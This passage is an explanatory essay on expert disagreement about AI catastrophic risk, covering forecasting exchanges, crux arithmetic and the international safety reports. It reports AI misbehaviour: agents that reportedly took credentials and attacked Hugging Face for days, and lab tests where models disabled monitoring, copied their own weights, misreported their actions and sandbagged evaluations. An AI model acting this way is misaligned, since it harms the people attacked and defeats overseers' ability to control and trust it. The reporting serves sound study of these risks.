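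Some readers thought this had not been a fair test, because participants had 172 questions to get through and few of them could argue well for worrying about AI. The institute therefore ran a second study, on AI alone, in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out where and why they do. Eleven skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked on it for eight weeks (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

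### Six steps

The organizers first choose participants, either from the two extremes or from the whole range of opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the extremes. Their skeptics had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and the researchers expected the concerned participants to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Choosing the extremes leaves out the many AI researchers whose estimates lie in between. Organizers can also easily end up with people who are unusually hard to persuade. These skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had already stayed below 1% through months of discussion in the tournament. To find concerned participants, the organizers began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, so the funder's contacts influenced who represented that side.

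Next, participants need to forecast the same outcome by the same date. The study asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The definition is precise, but it doesn't include a future in which billions of people live on under the permanent control of machines. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly by moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover". The lower estimate looked like a step toward the skeptics, but the participant may have been just as worried as before.

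Each person then records an estimate and the reasons for it, alone and before any discussion, because people who have heard a respected colleague's number tend to drift toward it. Organizers have to choose whether to ask for percentages or odds, since the two can produce very different answers for small risks. They should also check the entries for typing errors. One skeptic mistyped an initial forecast, and the correction looked at first like a change of mind.

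Participants can exchange reasons in writing, in conversation or both. In the 2023 study, most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes together. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when the forum became combative. A less visible problem is that an exchange can end up teaching only one side. The skeptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and three question sessions with experts on AI risk. An equal exchange would also have given the concerned group a reading list from the skeptics.

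Participants then propose cruxes, and the organizers turn the best ones into questions with a deadline and a way to settle them. This group and the staff produced about 250 ideas. Everyone spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. A crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. The skeptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they thought the chance of this was only about 0.2%, so they did not expect to learn much from that question.

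Vague wording can also make a crux hard to resolve. One question was whether developers would try to disable one of their own expensive AI systems after it had shown "power-seeking behavior". OpenAI began stopping test runs in July 2026 after its agents had taken credentials from Hugging Face, and two fair-minded judges could easily disagree about whether that counts.

Finally, participants record their estimates again and say what changed them. The main complication is that news during the eight weeks may also change their estimates. Organizers could account for this by putting the same questions to a few similar people who take no part in the discussion. They should also ask everyone again once the cruxes have been settled, since people may not change their minds as they said they would.

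### What eight weeks changed

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, before | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
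| Concerned, after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Five of them raised their estimates for reasons other than the typing error, and four lowered them. In the concerned group, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of those six cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

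The gap between the medians therefore narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, and much of that change probably had little to do with the exchange. The nearest members of the two groups ended up closer than the medians suggest, with the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4% and the most worried skeptic at 2%.

### A crux can be good and still widen the gap

Suppose two people agree that one question matters: whether independent testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. All the figures in this example are invented. The concerned person thinks there is a 40% chance that testers will find this. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 38% if they do and at 8% if they don't. Her estimate today should then be

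0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 8% = 20%.

The skeptic gives the crux a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 4% if it proves true and 0.67% if it proves false. His estimate today is

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.67% ≈ 1%.

The two people start 19 points apart. The gap grows to 34 points (38 − 4) if the crux proves true and shrinks to about 7 (8 − 0.67) if it proves false. In both cases they move in the same direction, but she moves further.

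Whether they have grown apart also depends on whether they measure the gap in percentage points or as a ratio. As a ratio, the gap shrinks either way. Her estimate is 20 times his today, but would be 9.5 times his if the crux proved true and 12 times his if it proved false. The choice of measure can matter in practice. If the skeptic would support strict licensing once he put the risk above 3%, then both would support the same law if the crux proved true, even though their estimates would be 15 points further apart.

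A good crux therefore need not bring agreement, as long as resolving it would change each person's estimate by an amount they have stated beforehand. Participants can also use the arithmetic to check that their estimates are consistent. Someone who says 20% today, but would say 38% if the crux proves true and 25% if it proves false, has made a mistake, because today's figure has to lie between the other two.

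Real participants' answers had the same structure. The table compares the invented pair with two pairs from the study, identified by aliases.

| Crux, by 2030 | Concerned person now | Skeptic now | Gap now | Gap if true | Gap if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% | 1% | 19 points | 34 | 7 |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown (Yael and Blake) | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 points | 30.3 | 19.2 |
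| Three of five named safety researchers say they have halved their risk estimates (Riley and Claire) | 30% | 0.0000001% | 30 points | 15 | 33.8 |

The METR question was the best one the study found for reducing disagreement. For 49 of the 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, some version of it was expected to narrow the gap more than any other question. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that for Yael and Blake, the typical pair, the answer would remove on average only about 1.2 of the 22.7 points, or 5%. Most of that would come from a negative answer, which would make the concerned side slightly less worried. The July 2026 attack doesn't settle the question, because a positive answer requires METR or a similar group to conclude that leading models have all three abilities.

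The question about safety researchers, by contrast, is expected to increase disagreement by about 10%. If Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda and two others became much less worried, Riley's estimate would halve, narrowing the gap with Claire's. But both Riley and Claire think this is unlikely, and Riley will become slightly more worried if it doesn't happen.

Six questions would not have changed the typical estimate in either group. They included whether the American economy grows by 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government requires tests before developers release AI systems, and whether the subject divides the American parties. People often argue about these things as if the larger dispute depended on them. After the opinions of people like themselves, the questions that mattered most to the skeptics' estimates were whether a technology capable of killing everyone was coming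 and whether an AI had swung an election. The concerned group's estimates depended most on war between major powers, dangerous abilities in AI systems and progress on alignment. Answering one group's questions might therefore leave the other group's estimates unchanged.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together, so the cruxes might explain more in combination than one at a time.

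### Why the two sides stayed apart

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its summary of the other group's case closely matched what that group had written. The organizers judged the match themselves, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But the skeptics who had put in 80 hours, far more than the few minutes of reading in Field's experiment, still gave a median of 0.12%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, report a similar pattern in the wider field, where people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

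#### Different pictures of how the world changes

The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large animals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups nevertheless thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics pointed to important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that society would choose not to deploy such systems widely.

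If timing is a large part of the disagreement, the estimates should converge over a longer period. The study asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The table gives the median chance that AI causes at least one of them. (The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median.)

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
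|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Two changes to the question produced the last row, which people sometimes cite as evidence that the two sides almost agree. Broadening the question from extinction to serious harm in general cut the ratio between the groups from well over 100 to about 5, with the date still at 2100. Extending the period then cut it to 1.3. Nobody will be able to check a forecast for the year 3023, and many participants stressed that they had little trust in their own long-range numbers.

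How people picture change also affects how they interpret the same event. The study asked how economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would affect the likelihood of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that only very powerful and therefore dangerous AI could produce such growth, others that people must have learned to control AI if it was doing so much useful work. Both sides of the risk debate were split on this question, so growth figures alone would resolve very little of their disagreement.

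#### Different burdens of proof

Some safety researchers think many AI researchers worry too little about catastrophic risk because they confuse two kinds of caution. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most in heavy trucks. In their view, many AI researchers forecast like the accountant and treat modest predictions as responsible, when decisions about a dangerous technology need the engineer's caution. These researchers then wait for clear proof of danger, which Yudkowsky argued in 2017 would never come because people would always be able to dispute the signs. So far, the arguments over the Hugging Face attack have gone much as he expected.

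The exchange supports part of this explanation. The skeptics gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted demonstrations instead. Each side also put the burden of proof on the other. Skeptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said many things would have to go right for it to survive.

That choice can greatly change the estimate. If five independent things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If five independent things must all go right to avoid one, again at 50% each, the chance of survival is about 3% and the risk is about 97%. Neither list is illogical, but the first treats survival as the default and the second treats catastrophe as the default. Real steps are rarely independent, which makes both figures too extreme. Two people in an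 exchange could each write both lists and then argue about which steps are necessary.

The explanation fits less well in other respects. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, so even the demonstration that skeptics asked for would leave most of the disagreement in place. These skeptics were also willing to plan for a catastrophe they thought unlikely. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance.

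#### Distrust of the other side's experts

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would change their own estimates a good deal if the tournament's median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more. But seven of the nine skeptics who answered said that a change of mind among safety researchers would make no difference to them. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group gave superforecasters' views somewhat more weight than the skeptics gave safety researchers', though much less than it gave the views of its own experts.

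If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is a likelier explanation for the pattern than tribal loyalty. Either way, a crux that one side's experts will judge is nearly useless to the other side, so organizers should prefer questions that a measurement or an agreed neutral panel can settle.

### Whose forecasts have held up

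A record of accurate forecasts might give each side a reason to trust the other's experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 2022 forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
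|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. By Bayes' rule, someone undecided about which group's picture of AI progress to trust should have moved from 50% to about 79% in the experts' favor on that result alone. However, the four results are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them.

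The experts had no such advantage on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts had expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Expecting slow change therefore worked well for most of the questions but poorly for AI benchmarks.

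The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views of the long-term risks. A concerned researcher can fairly say that the superforecasters misjudged AI progress, and a skeptic can answer that accuracy over three years has so far given no indication of who is right about 2100. More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

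Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's effect and moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months.

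This was a survey, not an exchange, and it covered the size of AI's effects rather than their danger. Even so, events seem to have brought the groups closer on this question than months of argument had on extinction. Superforecasters in the panel now expect human-level AI slightly earlier than the experts do, in 2047 rather than 2050. If they were calm mainly because they expected AI to progress slowly, their estimates of the risk should have risen too. An easy way to check whether they have would be to ask the 22 participants from 2023 the original question again.

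### What the authors of *AI 2027* and their critics agree about

An exchange can also aim to find out how much the participants already agree on. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. The two groups debated in public several times, and the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find middle ground hard to reach and say it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another.

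At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a text that both groups of authors rewrote until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out eleven points of agreement.

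About half of the points of agreement concern what AI will do. Both groups thought that AI systems could match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but that the same systems might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. The other points mostly concern action. Both groups thought that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors, and that whistleblowers should have better protection. They also thought that governments need staff who can follow the technology, and should watch for any company whose AI is improving very rapidly in secret.

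Some of the agreement is conditional, so both groups can accept the same statements while expecting very different things over the next decade. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal at all. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, and say that if it did arrive, their framework would have failed. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

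Both sides also agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. That advice looked sound after the summer of 2026. They disagree about strong AGI, because *AI 2027* predicts that the outside safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor favor will fail as the systems become increasingly superhuman.

One of the shared expectations now looks less accurate. According to Asterisk, both groups said that AI before strong AGI would mostly be a tool, unable to operate on its own for long periods. OpenAI's agents, as a group, kept up a message board and an attack for days without anyone directing them, though no single agent necessarily lasted that long. An exchange is unlikely to expose a mistake that both sides share, which is a reason to publish the points of agreement with dates and check them too.

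The two groups said they would keep working together on measurements that could show early which of their two futures was arriving. Benchmark scores are a poor choice because both groups expect AI systems to reach the top of them. The flight booking is also a poor choice because neither group would be surprised if it failed. A more promising measure is how much AI research as a whole speeds up as AI systems do more of it. *AI 2027* predicts a dramatic acceleration once the work is fully automated, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles, such as the need for real-world data, to hold it back.

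## Writing joint reports and public statements

A handful of people can redraft a text until all of them accept it, as Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors did, but several hundred people cannot. Researchers who want to show what a larger group thinks have mostly written long reports that set out evidence and disagreements, or short statements for people to sign. Readers can check a report claim by claim and accept only parts of it, whereas a signature covers a whole text and reveals little about why the person signed.

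### How the International AI Safety Report is made

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, then three groups reviewed the combined draft: an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers decided which comments to adopt. They made no policy recommendations.

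According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one member of the panel. China is one of the 29. The United States had a member on the 2024 panel, from its Department of Commerce, but none in 2026. Bengio has said that American officials commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. Most frontier developers are American, so the government with the most power over them has not endorsed the report.

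The report's contributors hold a wide range of views. Sayash Kapoor was a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were senior advisers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer. Yann LeCun, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are not listed in any role. The report therefore reflects what people across the middle of the dispute could work with, and it would be useful to know which of its sentences LeCun and Soares would also accept.

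OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 draft. In 2024 Bengio had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, but he acknowledged that they had driven most of the recent progress and were also researching the risks. Excluding companies means the writers miss evidence that nobody else has, but if companies take part, readers may wonder which passages they persuaded the writers to soften. Publishing every comment with the writers' reply, as the UN's climate panel does, would let readers check.

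The 2026 edition also covers less than the 2025 one. Bengio and his colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and left the broader questions largely to a new UN panel. Researchers who study fairness and social harm will find fewer of their concerns in it, so it is less useful to them as a shared reference than the 2025 edition was.

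### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

The 2026 report defines loss of control more narrowly than Russell does. Its definition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet that definition because OpenAI stopped its agents.

Bengio and colleagues say such an event would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. For each of these three conditions, the table lists the evidence they give and the people in this dispute whose views depend on it most.

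| Condition | Evidence up to the end of 2025 | Where people differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated monitoring, and one copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. Models failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. | LeCun expects present methods to fall short of the necessary abilities. MIRI's staff do not. |
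| Tendency | An early chatbot threatened a user. Some models gave false accounts of what they had done, or scored lower on tests when told that a high score would restrict them. | Colin Fraser sees no real evidence that models will pursue goals that end in human deaths. Christiano thinks training can reward power-seeking. |
| Opportunity | Much depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. | Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can keep control here if they invest enough. Christiano doubts that present methods of oversight will last. |

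The three conditions can also show where two estimates diverge. Suppose that Ana and Ben (both invented) each give a 90% chance that AI systems will have the necessary abilities by 2050. Given those abilities, Ana puts the tendency to use them at 50% and Ben at 10%. Given both, she puts the opportunity at 80% and he puts it at 20%. Their estimates are

Ana: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%

Ben: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.8%

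Her estimate is 20 times his, although they agree completely about how capable AI will become. To narrow their disagreement, they need evidence on how often capable models act against instructions and how carefully companies restrict what those models can access, rather than another benchmark result.

The chapter's main weakness is its age. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when it could say that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" and that agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks. The attack on Hugging Face the following July already cast some doubt on that. The chapter also noted that the length of task agents could manage was doubling about every seven months, so readers had some warning that this part would go out of date quickly.

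### How each edition states dissent

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) acknowledges its contributors' disagreements in both the summary and the conclusion: "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Computer Weekly's coverage focused mainly on the disagreement, but also noted that the experts broadly agreed on the need to understand the technology better.

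The 2024 edition ends with a page headed "Differing views". Bengio and the report's staff tried to reach consensus within the advisory panel, then offered to note the views of any members who still disagreed. The page records the views of one of the panel's 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. He thought the tone was excessively negative and could make policymakers believe that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

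These objections are reasonable, but they concern tone and coverage. A reader cannot learn from that page which contributors thought extinction plausible, or why. Also, only the panel of nominees had the option. Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about much of this subject, were both senior advisers in 2024, so they could not record their differences there.

The 2026 edition acknowledges disagreement more mildly, stating that contributors "differ on some points". Its contents list has no page of differing views. Disagreement appears in the chapters instead, usually as a contrast between "some experts" and "others". On loss of control, the report cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that such outcomes are not. It also separates two reasons for doubt, that AI will never have the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous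 behavior in time. This is more useful than the 2024 page for following the argument, because it leads readers to the reasons on each side.

It still doesn't show how many people hold each view. If 30 writers were asked, "some experts" could mean two of them or 28. The two editions also explain the disagreement differently. In 2024 the contributors traced it to expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well that will work and how fast AI will advance. In 2026 they traced it to AI's future abilities, how it behaves and how people deploy it. Society's response, which influenced several of the concerned forecasters in the 2023 exchange, is no longer a separate item on the list.

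An anonymous vote would fix much of this. Each writer and adviser could mark the twenty most important sentences as "agree", "disagree" or "cannot judge", and the report could print the totals beside them. If 29 of 30 agreed that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and 12 agreed that loss of control is more likely than not this century, readers would know that only the first claim belonged in a shared baseline.

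### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States and China, and they serve as individuals, not as their governments' representatives. Their terms last three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

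The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was published on July 1, ten days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them is accumulating. It also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's means of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Much of the rest concerns unequal access to AI, languages that models handle badly, jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. Someone who thinks the serious harms are social and already happening will therefore find more to agree with here than in Bengio's other report.

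The UN asked the panel to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. But Ressa told reporters that members had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This requirement conflicts with documenting disagreement, because a question on which scientists are evenly split can never meet it. Members affirm only broad agreement with the text and don't have to endorse every point. The contents list includes a section on gaps in the evidence but none on differences between members.

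The two reports are not fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. When both reports conclude that control of future systems is uncertain, their agreement should count as stronger evidence than one report alone but weaker evidence than two independent reports.

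In July, governments discussed the panel's findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the UN invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has promised short briefs on fast-moving subjects and another annual report in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a faster schedule, in which each working group would publish a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. The short briefs may well matter more than the annual report, since the facts changed within weeks over the summer.

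### Agreeing on research and on red lines

Scientists have found it easier to agree on what to study than on how dangerous AI is. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts the work into three areas. Assessment means measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development means building systems that reliably do what people intend. Control means monitoring systems after release and being able to step in.

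People with very different estimates can support this list. LeCun thinks the summer's incidents came from bad test environments, which better assessment and control would address. Bengio wants all three. The report also identifies research that rivals have a selfish reason to share, much as competing aircraft makers exchange information about accidents because a crash frightens everyone's passengers. But a list of priorities doesn't show how much each signer would give up for them, which would indicate how worried they are. Someone who would spend 1% of a research budget on the list and someone who would spend half can both sign it.

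The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went further. The first four took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao have been among the main participants. In Beijing they proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
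- taking actions to increase its power unduly
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- persistently misleading its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines

The limit on cyberattacks that the scientists wrote in 2024 sounded exact, but people who accepted it could still disagree about whether OpenAI's agents crossed it in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The answer depends on how they read a few words, since they have to judge whether the harm was equivalent to a serious financial loss.

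The dialogues are further evidence that some Chinese scientists worry about losing control of AI. They can't show how many do, because the participants chose to attend a meeting about extreme risks.

### What the climate panel had

People often suggest that AI needs an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization created in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors review published work, scientists and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. Yoshua Bengio's team, which writes the International AI Safety Report, and the UN's scientific panel on AI keep full control over their text. This protects them from political editing but makes it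 easier for governments to ignore what they write.

The IPCC also took a long time to reach firm conclusions. In 1995 it said that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it said that people had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and it raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Neither AI report attaches such a probability to loss of control.

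Climate scientists could move up this scale because they had an observed record. Thermometer readings go back to the nineteenth century, and scientists have measured carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. AI researchers have benchmark scores, but the United Nations panel lists several reasons to distrust them. Models may have memorized the answers, a growing number of tests are too easy, and some models can tell that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. Governments also mostly see only the test results that companies choose to share. The record of incidents only began to build up in the summer of 2026, and it still lacks a count of test runs.

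Climate scientists also had *shared models*. Since 1995, research groups in many countries have run the same scenarios through their own computer models and compared the results. If two models disagree about warming, researchers can often trace the difference to a particular part, such as how each one handles clouds. Researchers have no such models for loss of control. The closest equivalent in the 2026 report is a set of four OECD scenarios for AI up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to a sharp acceleration. Forecasters with different views could each estimate the risk in every scenario. That would show whether they disagree about how fast AI will advance or about what happens if it does, though they would still be comparing opinions rather than calculations.

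Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement could hide less certain but more extreme possibilities. They cited the panel's 2007 report, which projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists had no agreed way to model it. The report disclosed the omission, but a coastal planner who saw only the numbers could still have taken 59 centimeters for the worst case.

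In AI, a rule that admits only what nearly everyone accepts could leave out both the possibility of a very rapid takeoff and the view that control will turn out to be an ordinary engineering problem. The report would then describe a middle position that few people hold. The UN's preliminary report included catastrophe despite the consensus rule, so the members were not simply avoiding the subject. But the field is much younger than climate science was in 1995, and its experts still disagree about basic concepts. For now, an accurate account of the disagreement may be more useful to governments than a carefully worded agreement.

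### Six public texts

Public statements are shorter and get more attention. The table compares five of them with a September 2026 research paper that worked much like a public statement, because 22 people put their names to one warning. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported on the paper under the headline "Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study".

| Text | Wording | Who signed | Demand | Result |
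|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, January 2015 | AI systems "must do what we want them to do" | thousands, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind | more research on making AI robust and beneficial | Elon Musk gave $10 million, and the institute funded 37 projects |
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | more than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4; a government moratorium if companies refuse | no leading developer announced a pause |
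| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | reducing extinction risk "should be a global priority" | hundreds, including Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei | no particular measure | wide publicity; governments met at Bletchley Park six months later |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | more than 100,000, including Hinton, Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon | a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | no international ban by autumn 2026 |
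| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | a petition for a way to slow development | more than 1,100 employees of AI companies at launch | the means to slow down | Amodei called for a slowdown in September; Zuckerberg opposed one |
| Paper of September 2026 | AI might automate research projects that take months by mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations | 22 authors | a long argument, with no petition for others to sign | too recent to judge |

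The last column lists what followed each text, but the text did not always cause it. Amodei, for example, had his own reasons for calling for a slowdown, including the incidents at his company. The 2015 letter has the clearest result, probably because a single donor could provide what its signatories asked for.

### Specific demands and narrower support

The more specific a demand is, the fewer kinds of people will support it. The proposed ban in the table still attracted far more signatures than the one-sentence statement on extinction, mostly because anyone with an internet connection could sign the call for a ban, while the organizers of the extinction statement sought out experts and public figures.

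Following the same people from one text to the next is a better test. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis all signed the 2015 letter, which called for research. All but LeCun signed the sentence calling the reduction of extinction risk a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Only Bengio signed the pause letter, which specified a model, a length of time and a starting date. Their support falls in the expected order, though four famous people are a tiny sample, and their jobs and opinions changed over those ten years.

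More of the four supported the ban than the six-month pause, even though a ban sounds more drastic. The pause would have stopped work already under way, while the ban applied to systems nobody had built and included conditions for lifting it. People seem more willing to support a large sacrifice later than a smaller one now.

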